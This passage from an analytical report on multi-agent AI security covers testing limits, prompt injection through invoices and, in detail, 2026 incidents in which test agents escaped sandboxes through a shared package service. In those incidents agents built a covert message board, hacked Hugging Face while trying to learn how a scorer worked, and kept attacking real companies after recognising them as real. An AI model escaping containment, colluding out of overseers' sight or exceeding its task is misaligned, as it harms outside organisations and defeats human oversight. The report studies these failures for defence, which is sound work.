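The proof is short because the dangerous rule is part of the setup. Spera calls the example intentionally minimal and acknowledges that security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. He works for a company, Minerva CQ, and the paper's methods are the subject of a provisional patent. The paper's method for checking a group of agents is more useful. An analyst lists the smallest unsafe combinations of abilities, and a group is unsafe exactly when its members' combined abilities include one of them. Checking whether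 a given combination belongs on the list is quick, although the paper wrongly describes it as computationally hard. The analyst can apply the rules to the combination, then repeat this with each ability removed in turn. The difficulty is that the list can become very long.

The check requires knowing all the rules and all the forbidden abilities in advance, which is difficult when other companies run the tools and can change them. Spera also assumes that agents never lose an ability they have gained. This is fairly realistic, since taking away an agent's access to a price list doesn't remove the prices already in its prompt.

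*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) obtains a more positive result by limiting where data can go. The paper addresses "permission laundering", its term for when an agent passes every tool's permission check but still, for example, sends an outsider a summary of a confidential document. The system gives each piece of data a list of the places it may go. When an agent combines two pieces, the result may go only to places on both lists.

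Suppose a price list may be shared with employees and the accounts database, and a supplier's letter with employees and that supplier. A summary of both may then be shared only with employees. Under this form of information-flow labelling, data can lose permitted recipients as it moves through a chain of tools but can't gain any.

Jiang and colleagues built the system as a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools. They claim safety only if the files describing the tools are trustworthy and the proxy can see the data move. Their claim also covers only explicit flows, in which the data itself passes from one place to another. It doesn't cover an agent that accepts a supplier's offer only when the offer fits a confidential budget, because the acceptance reveals something about the budget without containing any of it.

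### Failures between ordinary cloud systems

Parts that each work as specified can also fail together in ordinary software. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) examines failures in which two cloud systems each met their own specifications but made different assumptions about each other. An older example is the Mars Climate Orbiter, for which one team used metric units and another used US customary units.

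The team read 55 public incident reports: 20 recent ones each from Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, and all 15 that Amazon Web Services had published with a summary. They attributed 11 (20%) to failures of this kind. These 11 incidents lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and eight also disrupted other services. In one, a Google monitoring tool that was no longer registered reported that Google's User-ID system was using 0 resources. A quota system treated this as the expected load and cut the resources available to User-ID, which disrupted YouTube and Gmail.

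The 20% figure is rough. Cloud companies typically publish reports only on their most severe incidents, and those reports often had so little detail that the researchers had to use their own judgement.

Tang and colleagues studied the causes of failures in seven open-source systems that companies often run together. They found 1,428 serious, resolved problem reports that mentioned at least two of the systems, chose 360 at random and had two people classify each one. In that sample, 120 reports described failures caused by mismatched assumptions.

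| What the systems disagreed about | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 61 (51%) | The storage system HDFS gave a compressed file's size as −1. Spark, which processes data, stopped because it expected a size of zero or more. |
| Configuration and monitoring | 39 (32%) | Spark told YARN, which manages computing resources, that failed jobs had succeeded. |
| Scheduling and control | 20 (17%) | Flink, another data processor, asked YARN for resources every half second. When YARN was slow to reply, Flink asked again for everything still outstanding, which led to thousands of requests. |

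The most common data problem was disagreement about how data was structured or what its values meant, which accounted for 32 cases. Of the configuration and monitoring failures, 30 involved configuration, and in 18 of those a setting was silently ignored or overridden. The Flink failure was a feedback loop because the extra requests overloaded YARN and slowed it further.

None of this measures how often agents fail. Cloud systems exchange data in fixed formats, which engineers can write down and compare. Agents often work from ordinary text, like the German supplier's invoice for "1.250" euros. The lack of a fixed format could make mismatches more common, although a model may also detect an odd value that would crash Spark.

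Security failures are also likely to be harder to notice. In the open-source sample, 89 of the 120 failures involved a crash or something similar, so almost any test that triggered the problem would have revealed it. An agent that sends confidential prices to the wrong person can keep working normally, and a test will catch the leak only if someone has specified that the prices must stay confidential.

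A large set of tests can miss even the failures that cause crashes. Tang and colleagues found that only 6% of Spark's integration tests, which check that components work together, involved the other systems Spark depends on. They then built a tool to test Spark with Hive, a system for storing and querying tables, and found 15 new discrepancies in how the two handled the same data. The developers acknowledged nine.

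## What code review and pre-deployment tests miss

Companies mostly rely on code review and pre-deployment tests to catch software mistakes, and both catch many. But someone reviewing an agent's code sees only part of what determines the agent's behaviour, and testers can try only a tiny share of the situations the agent will meet.

### What the reviewed change leaves out

Suppose a developer at the furniture company gives the invoice agent a new tool that looks up suppliers in a public business register. The change is a dozen lines that add the address of the register's server and the name of the token the agent will use. A colleague reads the lines, correctly finds nothing wrong with them and approves the change. But whether the agent is still safe depends mostly on things outside those lines.

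| What shapes the agent's behaviour | Who can change it | What the code reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model's provider, or anyone who can edit the agent's settings | At most, the model's name |
| Standing instructions | Whoever manages the prompt | Nothing, if the prompt is in an admin console instead of the code |
| Tool descriptions | Each tool's operator, at any time | The server's address |
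| Permissions | Administrators of the mail, order and payment systems | The name of a token, but not what it allows |
| Saved notes | Anyone whose text the agent reads and summarises | The code that saves notes, but not the notes |
| Other teams' services | Those teams | The call to the service, but not what the service does next |

The model version alone can matter a great deal, as Zhao and colleagues showed by comparing several models. Switching models may take only a one-word change in a settings file. If the provider updates a model without changing its name, the company has no change to review.

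A team can bring some of this into code review by keeping its prompts and approved tool descriptions in the same repository as its code. Schneider recommends recording each tool's description at approval so that the team can notice later changes. But the company can't add mail that hasn't arrived yet to its repository, and it doesn't control how the payment provider reviews its own code.

### How many planted flaws people find

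Reviewers also miss flaws that are visible in the code they are reading. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, had 146 people, most of them software developers, review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Each person's code contained one of two security flaws, either of which could be spotted from those lines alone. Of the 80 people whose code allowed SQL injection, 52 found the problem. The other 66 had code that accepted an amount without checking it, so a user could benefit by entering a negative number, and only 14 of them noticed.

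The researchers then told the people who had missed the flaw in their code that it contained one. Another 13 found the SQL injection and another 7 found the unchecked amount, but 60 people never found their flaw. Both flaws came from a failure to check input, but SQL injection is a well-known attack with a recognisable pattern in the code. Prompt injection has no such pattern, because the line that adds an email to an agent's prompt looks the same whether the email is harmless or malicious.

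Reviewers find many more security flaws when they are asked to look for them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a code change with two flaws. It exposed sensitive information in an error message, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. Of 33 people with no special instructions, 1 found the exposed information and 7 found the MD5 problem. Of 41 people asked to look for security problems, 19 found the exposed information and 25 found the MD5 problem. Security checklists did not improve the results further, even when the researchers tailored one to these two flaws.

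One person who missed the MD5 problem explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Many companies have one, but if the security team assumes that code reviewers will catch such problems, nobody checks for them.

Both experiments had volunteers review unfamiliar code online, so the exact rates may not apply to a team reviewing its own work. Still, more than half of the reviewers told to look for security problems missed the exposed information. Two such reviewers working independently would both miss it about 29% of the time.

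### AI reviewers

AI reviewers have found larger shares of planted flaws, though in different code and with different flaws. In *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), attacking AI models hid exploitable memory flaws in maintenance work on 14 widely used open-source libraries, and three reviewing models tried to find and repair them. The researchers then reran each attack on the reviewed code and found that the reviewers had stopped between 85% and 91% of 1,088 working attacks.

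Their success depended heavily on how the attacker had hidden the flaw. The table gives the share of attacks that still worked after review.

| Where the attacker hid the flaw | Attacks | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one change, written from a task description | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| In one change, written to resemble the project's real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
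| In a history of 50 to 199 real changes, usually spread over several | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |

The last row is closest to the problem of agents that span several services, because a reviewer may have to combine several changes to see the danger. Reviewers can also catch fewer attacks when they see more of the surrounding material. On the same 143 attacks, Sonnet 5 caught 90% when it saw only the altered changes and those that depended on them, but 80% when it saw the full history. Running the projects' own tests didn't help the reviewers, but adding a reviewer from another company did. It caught about two thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer had missed, and only 28 attacks got past all three.

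These reviewers' instructions named the kind of flaw to look for, an advantage that everyday reviewers often lack. The attackers couldn't see those instructions or revise an attack after a reviewer caught it. Yang and colleagues point out that a real attacker can cheaply test an automated reviewer many times.

Every flaw in that study was also in the code. AI reviewers have more trouble when code is wrong only because it breaks a rule recorded somewhere else. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) planted one bug in each of five short functions. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, Claude found all five in every run. When finding the bug required specialist knowledge that the code didn't contain, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between known values. All five reviews raised a concern about sorting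 instead and declared the function correct.

Five functions are too few to give a reliable rate, but the difficulty is easy to understand. Suppose the furniture company has a rule that a supplier's email may never change a bank account, but nobody has written it down. A reviewer of either kind may then read code that breaks the rule and see nothing unusual.

A reviewer that catches more flaws may also object to more harmless changes. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) compared several AI models as reviewers of scientific code, using 47 planted defects and 69 clean changes. The models caught 31 to 46 of the defects and rejected 0 to 40 of the clean changes. The model that caught the most defects also rejected the most clean changes. Most of the objections to clean changes identified real weaknesses in the code or its tests, but a team may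 stop reading objections carefully if it gets them on more than half of its harmless changes.

### More code for each reviewer

AI also writes much of the code that now needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed code changes per engineer. By the end of the study, developers were proposing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, and AI had written about 90% of them. The number of reviewers had grown only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

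The company coped mainly by having AI review the changes. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became less detailed, with people leaving written comments on about 21% of all changes, down from about 39%.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but much weaker evidence about security. An ordinary bug usually annoys somebody and gets fixed, but a flaw that lets a supplier's email trigger a payment can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. He et al. warn that their measures miss defects and incidents. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and didn't limit its developers' spending on it.

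Reviewers check less closely when they trust the work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, describes an experiment in which reviewers checked AI-drafted briefs, 30% of which contained an error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, reviewers looked up at least one figure in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, reviewers looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs. Reviewers corrected the error every time they looked up a line that exposed it, so the errors got through because reviewers didn't check.

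### What code review catches well

Opinions on the value of code review for security vary widely. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites OWASP, which publishes security guidance for developers, as saying that code review is probably the most effective way to find security bugs early. It also cites Edmundson and colleagues, who thought manual review might be impractical because finding one flaw can take several reviewers. Thompson and Wagner, whom Braz and colleagues cite, studied more than three thousand open-source projects and concluded that code review reduces security bugs.

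These views are compatible if reviewers are good at recognising familiar flaws in the lines they read, such as a password left in the code or a database query that runs text from a user as code. Review can also catch many defects that other checks miss. In the astrophysics project, most of the planted defects reached the saved code when the researchers removed the AI review.

Code review is especially useful for the ordinary software around the model. Suppose the company writes a short function that refuses payments to any account a person hasn't approved. A reviewer can read the function, confirm that every payment call goes through it and be fairly sure that it works. The reviewer doesn't need to predict what the model will do.

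### What a thousand clean runs can establish

Pre-deployment tests can cover the model's behaviour, which code review can't, but an agent can do too many things to test them all. An agent with 20 tools that makes five calls can make them in 20<sup>5</sup>, or 3.2 million, different sequences. At ten seconds each, trying every sequence once would take about a year, and would test each with only one set of inputs.

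Most of those sequences would never occur in practice, so testers can reasonably concentrate on the likely ones. Schneider goes too far when he argues that, because models are unpredictable, "Unit tests prove nothing". Repeated tests can establish an upper bound on how often an agent fails.

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean runs is about 5%, and at any higher rate it is lower. A tester who sees 1,000 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 0.3%. In general, the limit after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

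At that limit, an agent that runs 10,000 times a day would fail 30 times a day. The agent might also never fail, and the company can't tell which from 1,000 runs. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, it would need 30,000 clean runs. *Counting the Bandages* applies the same rule to deciding when people can stop reviewing AI work. If skipping review is acceptable below an error rate of *q*, it recommends about 3/*q* clean audits "on that kind of task" before people stop.

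A failure rate measured in testing is an average over a particular mix of inputs, so it doesn't apply to inputs an attacker chooses. Suppose one ordinary invoice in 100,000 contains wording that makes the agent pay the wrong account. A test with 1,000 ordinary invoices would miss the problem 99% of the time. At 10,000 invoices a day, the company could expect a wrong payment about every ten days. But an attacker who discovers the wording can put it in every invoice they send, and the agent will then pay the wrong account every time.

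The calculation also depends on testers recognising every failure, including leaks that don't stop the agent from working. A new model, prompt or tool can change the failure rate, so results from earlier runs may no longer apply.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A team might test its prompt injection defence on a fixed set of malicious texts. Blocking them all shows only that the defence works on those texts, and an attacker can keep writing new ones until one gets through.

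According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this has happened repeatedly, both to defences that mark off untrusted text and to defences that try to detect instructions hidden in it. The paper adds that attackers have needed little extra effort, and that the same thing happened earlier to defences for image-recognition models. It concludes that developers should treat the model as untrusted and enforce security rules outside it. It accepts that a more robust model makes the rest of the system's job easier, but says security shouldn't depend on it.

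The position paper draws on earlier research and real attacks and doesn't measure how long any particular defence lasts. Its argument is strongest when attackers can try many times. Schneider suggests giving each defence of this kind an estimated bypass rate instead of a pass or fail, and uses the example of a classifier that blocks about 85% of attacks. If each attempt independently had a 15% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who learned from each failure could do better.

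A red team that knows how a defence works and has time to revise its attacks tests the defence much better than a fixed list of attacks does. If the team fails, though, the company learns only that those people couldn't break the defence in the time they had.

### Agents tested alone

Even a skilled red team can miss a problem if it tests each agent separately. Schneider describes a hypothetical customer service system with four agents. One reads customers' messages, another finds information, a third changes accounts and moves money, and a fourth supervises and keeps the logs. A customer hides an instruction in a support ticket. The first agent passes it along in its summary, the third carries it out, and the fourth logs a legitimate request because, as Schneider writes, "no single agent behaves anomalously."

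Someone who tests the third agent alone has to write the messages it would get from the others. They would naturally write the messages those agents are supposed to send, which the third agent would handle correctly. AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow also depended on two agents working together.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise testing agents both alone and alongside other agents. They also recommend multi-agent red teaming, in which testers attack a group of agents working together, and chaos testing, which usually means causing failures on purpose to see how the rest of a system responds. The agencies give no figures on how many more problems these tests find than tests of single agents. The reasons to run them are cases such as AppOmni's and the fact that a test of one agent can't show how another will use its output.

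### What stand-ins leave out

A test of the invoice agent shouldn't move real money, so testers will probably replace the payment service with a stand-in, a small program that returns prepared replies. The team that writes the stand-in builds in its own beliefs about the real service, so the test can't reveal that those beliefs are wrong. For example, a Spark developer who believed that file sizes were never negative would have written a stand-in for HDFS that never returned −1, and the test would have missed the crash.

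A test stand-in for a service usually copies only the part the team uses. In a test of Copilot, a stand-in for Teams that just returned a finished preview wouldn't have contacted an outside server, so the test would have missed the route EchoLeak used.

Permissions can differ in the same way. If the stand-in accepts any token, the test won't show that the real token also lets the agent add new payees. A fresh test environment also has no history, so it lacks the false note about a supplier that the agent saved two months ago, and its mailbox contains only messages the testers thought to write.

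Artificial test environments may also change how a model behaves, because models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier Mythos model often wrongly reasoned that the real people it was targeting were simulated. More broadly, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening.

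### What better tests can reach

Most of these are arguably weaknesses of simple tests rather than of testing in general. Connecting the agent to real services, having red teams attack the whole system and releasing it gradually would each reveal problems that simpler tests miss.

Integration tests are good at finding mismatches in data, settings and permissions. With a test account at the payment provider, the company could learn how the real service handles a duplicate invoice, an amount written as "1.250" or a token with too many permissions. Tang and colleagues' work on Spark and Hive shows that even established software can benefit greatly from such tests. Integration tests work best when the team can specify the correct result in advance.

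Multi-agent red teaming can find attack paths that cross services. The people who found EchoLeak, the ServiceNow attack and the weakness in Google's repository tested running products or copies of them, which is a strong argument for this kind of test. But a company usually needs permission to attack another company's systems, so its red team may have to stop where those systems begin, even if the attack path continues into them.

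In a staged release, the company gives the agent more access and independence step by step. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this, along with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand the agent's access and when to take it back. The furniture company might begin by letting the agent propose payments that a person must release. After 3,000 correct proposals, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about 0.1%, this time for the company's real mail. That figure is valid only if the person keeps checking properly, and the reviews in *Counting the Bandages* show how easily checking can lapse. It also doesn't measure how often the agent fails under attack if no attacker sent an invoice during the trial.

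Better tests are most useful for failures that happen fairly often and for attacks that a capable team can think of and is allowed to try. They can't prove that no path exists from a stranger's email to a payment, detect a path that opens only after another company changes its service, or catch violations of a rule that nobody has written down. For these, someone has to examine the design, trace where outside text and authority can go, and decide what must never happen.

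That work can also make testing easier. If the payment service itself refuses any account that a person hasn't approved, and the agent can't change the list of approved accounts, none of the 3.2 million tool sequences can send money to a new account. Testers can then concentrate on the list and the refusal, which are ordinary software with predictable behaviour. They would still need a separate check on amounts.

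## The 2026 breakouts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments

Testing an agent can cause harm if the agent can reach real systems from the test environment. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that couldn't connect directly to the internet. But the agents all got their software from one internal service that could reach the internet.

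### One service behind many sandboxes

An agent working on a programming task often needs packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that developers publish online. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI didn't want its sandboxes to download packages directly from public sites, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Artifactory fetched packages from outside and passed them to the sandboxes.

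Each part of this setup had a sensible purpose. But Artifactory also stored files that agents in other sandboxes could see, and many of the agents logged in with the same credential. Agents could therefore pass text between sandboxes through Artifactory. They could also send requests through it to the internet. Neither route used the direct connections that OpenAI had blocked.

OpenAI says its network controls were meant to address these main risks: uncontrolled outbound traffic, connections to forbidden destinations, and poor visibility into what a model did on the network. The list doesn't include agents contacting each other.

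### From a stray note to an outage

Agents had been leaving stray files in Artifactory since at least 20 April. On 8 May, during training, an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on online documents it couldn't open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed. On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database file, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any other agent to upload the file. More agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. They did this with the credential OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw.

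By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access at about the same time. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw to gain administrator control of Artifactory. ExploitGym tests whether a model can break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden "flag" as proof.

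On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. The responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents carried on until Artifactory failed under the load late on 4 July.

Another alert followed on 5 July. This time the responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory, and took the service offline. OpenAI made its fixes on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July.

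| What agents had been doing | OpenAI's fix on 5 and 6 July | What agents did after the tests resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling Artifactory as administrators | Removed the shared credential from new test runs and blocked the flawed route | Regained administrator control on 13 July through another flaw |
| Reaching the internet through Artifactory | Restricted the kinds of request agents could make | Reached the internet again from 8 July through a different flaw |
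| Exchanging messages | None, although rebuilding Artifactory erased the old messages | Started a new message board on 8 July by putting messages in the names of folders |

The fixes addressed the break-in that the responders had found but left the architecture mostly unchanged. Separate test runs still shared a service they could write to, and that service could still contact the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or its significance. Yet one team had seen the board in May, and responders had identified it in June.

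### The attack on Hugging Face

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. From 11 to 13 July, agents used these credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's own software to run commands on 41 of its production servers, download four private code repositories and gain administrator-level access to a group of servers. They launched part of the attack from an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had put online without requiring a login.

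Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity connected to Artifactory. On 20 July, the two companies compared the credentials they had found and realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

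METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, and about 1,200 of them used the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

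Artifactory kept copies of the packages that agents requested, so the agents could detect each other even before any of them left a message. This violated noninterference, the property that one agent's actions don't affect what another can observe. Posting a message required no more permission than installing a package.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 tasks (22%) made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the software. But they believed the test's scorer would check how they got the flags, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

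METR's counts are more reliable than its account of motives. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on AI models to read most of the material. They found several errors in those models' work and expect they missed others. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says it mentioned any redaction important to its conclusions.

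### Why the isolation failed

OpenAI concluded that agents can combine several smaller problems into an attack path that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately." In July, for example, its responders addressed a flaw and a shared credential, but agents could still use Artifactory to reach each other and the internet.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains the failure using three long-established security principles.

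Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs for its task. The agents needed to install packages, but the way Artifactory worked let them use that permission to gain much wider internet access.

Complete mediation means checking every request against the security policy. OpenAI checked the sandboxes' direct connections, but Artifactory could send requests that the agents weren't allowed to send themselves. This made Artifactory a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

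Secure information flow means controlling where information can go after someone has gained access to it. Artifactory's shared storage connected test runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. Checking whether each agent was allowed to use Artifactory wouldn't have prevented this, because they all were.

These three principles are useful for more than explaining the failure afterwards, because each suggests a question that someone could have asked in April, such as whether every route to the internet passes through a check. Raftari (2026) adds in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that Artifactory had come to serve as a source of packages, a target for agents seeking more access and a shared memory. A security review of Artifactory as a package service would have covered only the first role.

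### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The first search had missed this incident because it left out some transcripts.

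In all four incidents, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines were connected to the internet. The cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, and neither company noticed.

| Model | What it did | What happened when it saw signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this case in depth |
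| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target | It recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it | It kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

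OpenAI's agents had to find software flaws to get out, while Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, but both cases were failures of scope. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that this effort missed tests, especially those run by outside companies. It also says that Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Another company controlled that configuration for these exercises.

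According to Raftari, Google's Gemini model accessed the systems of three real organisations in May, also during tests by Irregular and through an unintended internet connection. Google said that Gemini stopped each time. Raftari relied only on press reports and Google's statements, so the technical cause is less certain.

### Competing explanations

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but it withdrew that view in September. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, after editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

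In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models attacked only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

OpenAI's agents also behaved unsafely. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway, although a few refused. During training, OpenAI had sometimes rewarded the main model for solutions it reached by probing its surroundings. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a study that reproduces the incident, argues that some of the individual misbehaviours weren't egregious and that the harm came from their combination. For example, leaving a note in shared storage may look minor on its own.

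Better-behaved models would make such incidents rarer. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. At that scale, even very rare behaviour is likely to occur somewhere, and one agent's note was enough to start the message board.

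Evidence from other incidents also suggests that it's worth removing hazards from an agent's surroundings. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) attempted 108 replications of reported agent failures. Each had a matching version without the hazard that the original report blamed, such as a test program's connection to a company's live database. Agents built on five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. The rate without the hazard is low largely because the researchers built those versions so that the harm couldn't happen, so the rate with the hazard is more informative. The models usually avoided the mistake, but not nearly often enough for a company to rely on them.

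A faster response might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had evidence of the message board more than six weeks before the attack, and the responders on 27 June still had two weeks. In *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident*, Shostack blames the volume of testing, arguing that OpenAI ran more tests than its staff could make sense of. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Hugging Face was also slow to respond. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), its security tools connected the first signs of the attack but didn't rate the alert as serious enough to notify the on-call team.

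Volume doesn't fully explain the decision on 27 June, because the responders had correctly identified what the agents were doing. They may have lacked a reason to treat it as an emergency. If OpenAI's threat model had prohibited separate test runs from exchanging messages, the message board would have been a clear breach, whatever the agents used it for.

The most pessimistic explanation is that no sandbox can hold a sufficiently capable agent, because the agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses this objection, citing the cryptographer Matthew Green. The events of July give it some support. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a new flaw within a day or so of the tests resuming. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws. A company that fixes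 flaws one at a time may not keep up with agents that search for them continuously.

But Artifactory is a large, general-purpose program, and OpenAI had let agents send requests to it while testing their hacking skill. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident shows a need to apply security principles to shared services and indirect routes, not that containment must fail. It concedes that this is difficult when containment depends on such large services. Anthropic's incidents don't show whether containment must fail, because its models had nothing to break out of. When Anthropic later searched recent tests that used its own sandbox software, it found some misconfigurations but no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems. This is only modest evidence against the view that containment must fail, because it comes from one company's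 review of its own tests.

Poor scoping was the main reason these incidents were possible. The first message board didn't require a software flaw, and Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking through anything. Anthropic partly blames its models' behaviour, but believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. The two views are compatible, since test environments need to be isolated to contain reckless models.

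### What a wider map would have shown

If an analyst at OpenAI had drawn a data-flow diagram in April that included Artifactory and several sandboxes, rather than just one sandbox and its network rules, it would have had arrows in both directions between each sandbox and Artifactory, and between Artifactory and the internet. The analyst could have followed them from one sandbox to another and from any sandbox to the internet. When 1,200 agents are connected to one service, 719,400 pairs of agents could exchange messages through it, even if no two sandboxes are directly connected.

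To draw this, the analyst would have needed to know that the test runs shared Artifactory, that agents could write to it and that it could contact the internet. OpenAI had set up the sharing and the internet access itself, and someone could have checked the write access by trying to save a file.

How the analyst drew Artifactory would also have affected which threats the review covered. If the analyst had drawn it as an outside party, the usual STRIDE routine would have covered only spoofing and repudiation, neither of which fits this problem. Drawing it as OpenAI's own program would have prompted the analyst to ask what one agent could learn about another (information disclosure) and whether an agent could use Artifactory's internet access (elevation of privilege).

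The map couldn't have revealed the flaws in Artifactory, which neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. But the analyst could have asked what would happen if an agent took control of Artifactory, since the answer didn't depend on which flaw the agent used. That question might have led OpenAI to give each test run its own copy of the packages, with no connection to the internet. After the incident, OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment.

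OpenAI's map also wouldn't have included the flaws in Hugging Face's software, the 14 exposed credentials or the unprotected application on Modal. The agents could use these only after they had reached the internet, so OpenAI didn't need to know about them to see that the route out was dangerous. The map could have shown that hundreds of agents had the means to cooperate to cheat on a test, but not that they would do so.

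A map might not have helped Anthropic. Anthropic and Irregular both believed that the test machines had no internet access, so their map would have shown no connection to the internet, and the analysis would have found the exercises safe. To discover the mistake, someone had to try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every test and to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access. It also asks them to check that each task is solvable and to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open.

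## Mapping the system beyond the application

An analyst needs a way to choose what goes on the system map and a rule for where it ends. The map has to extend past one team's application to show attack paths that continue into another team's, but it can't include everything, because every service depends on others and the map would never be finished.

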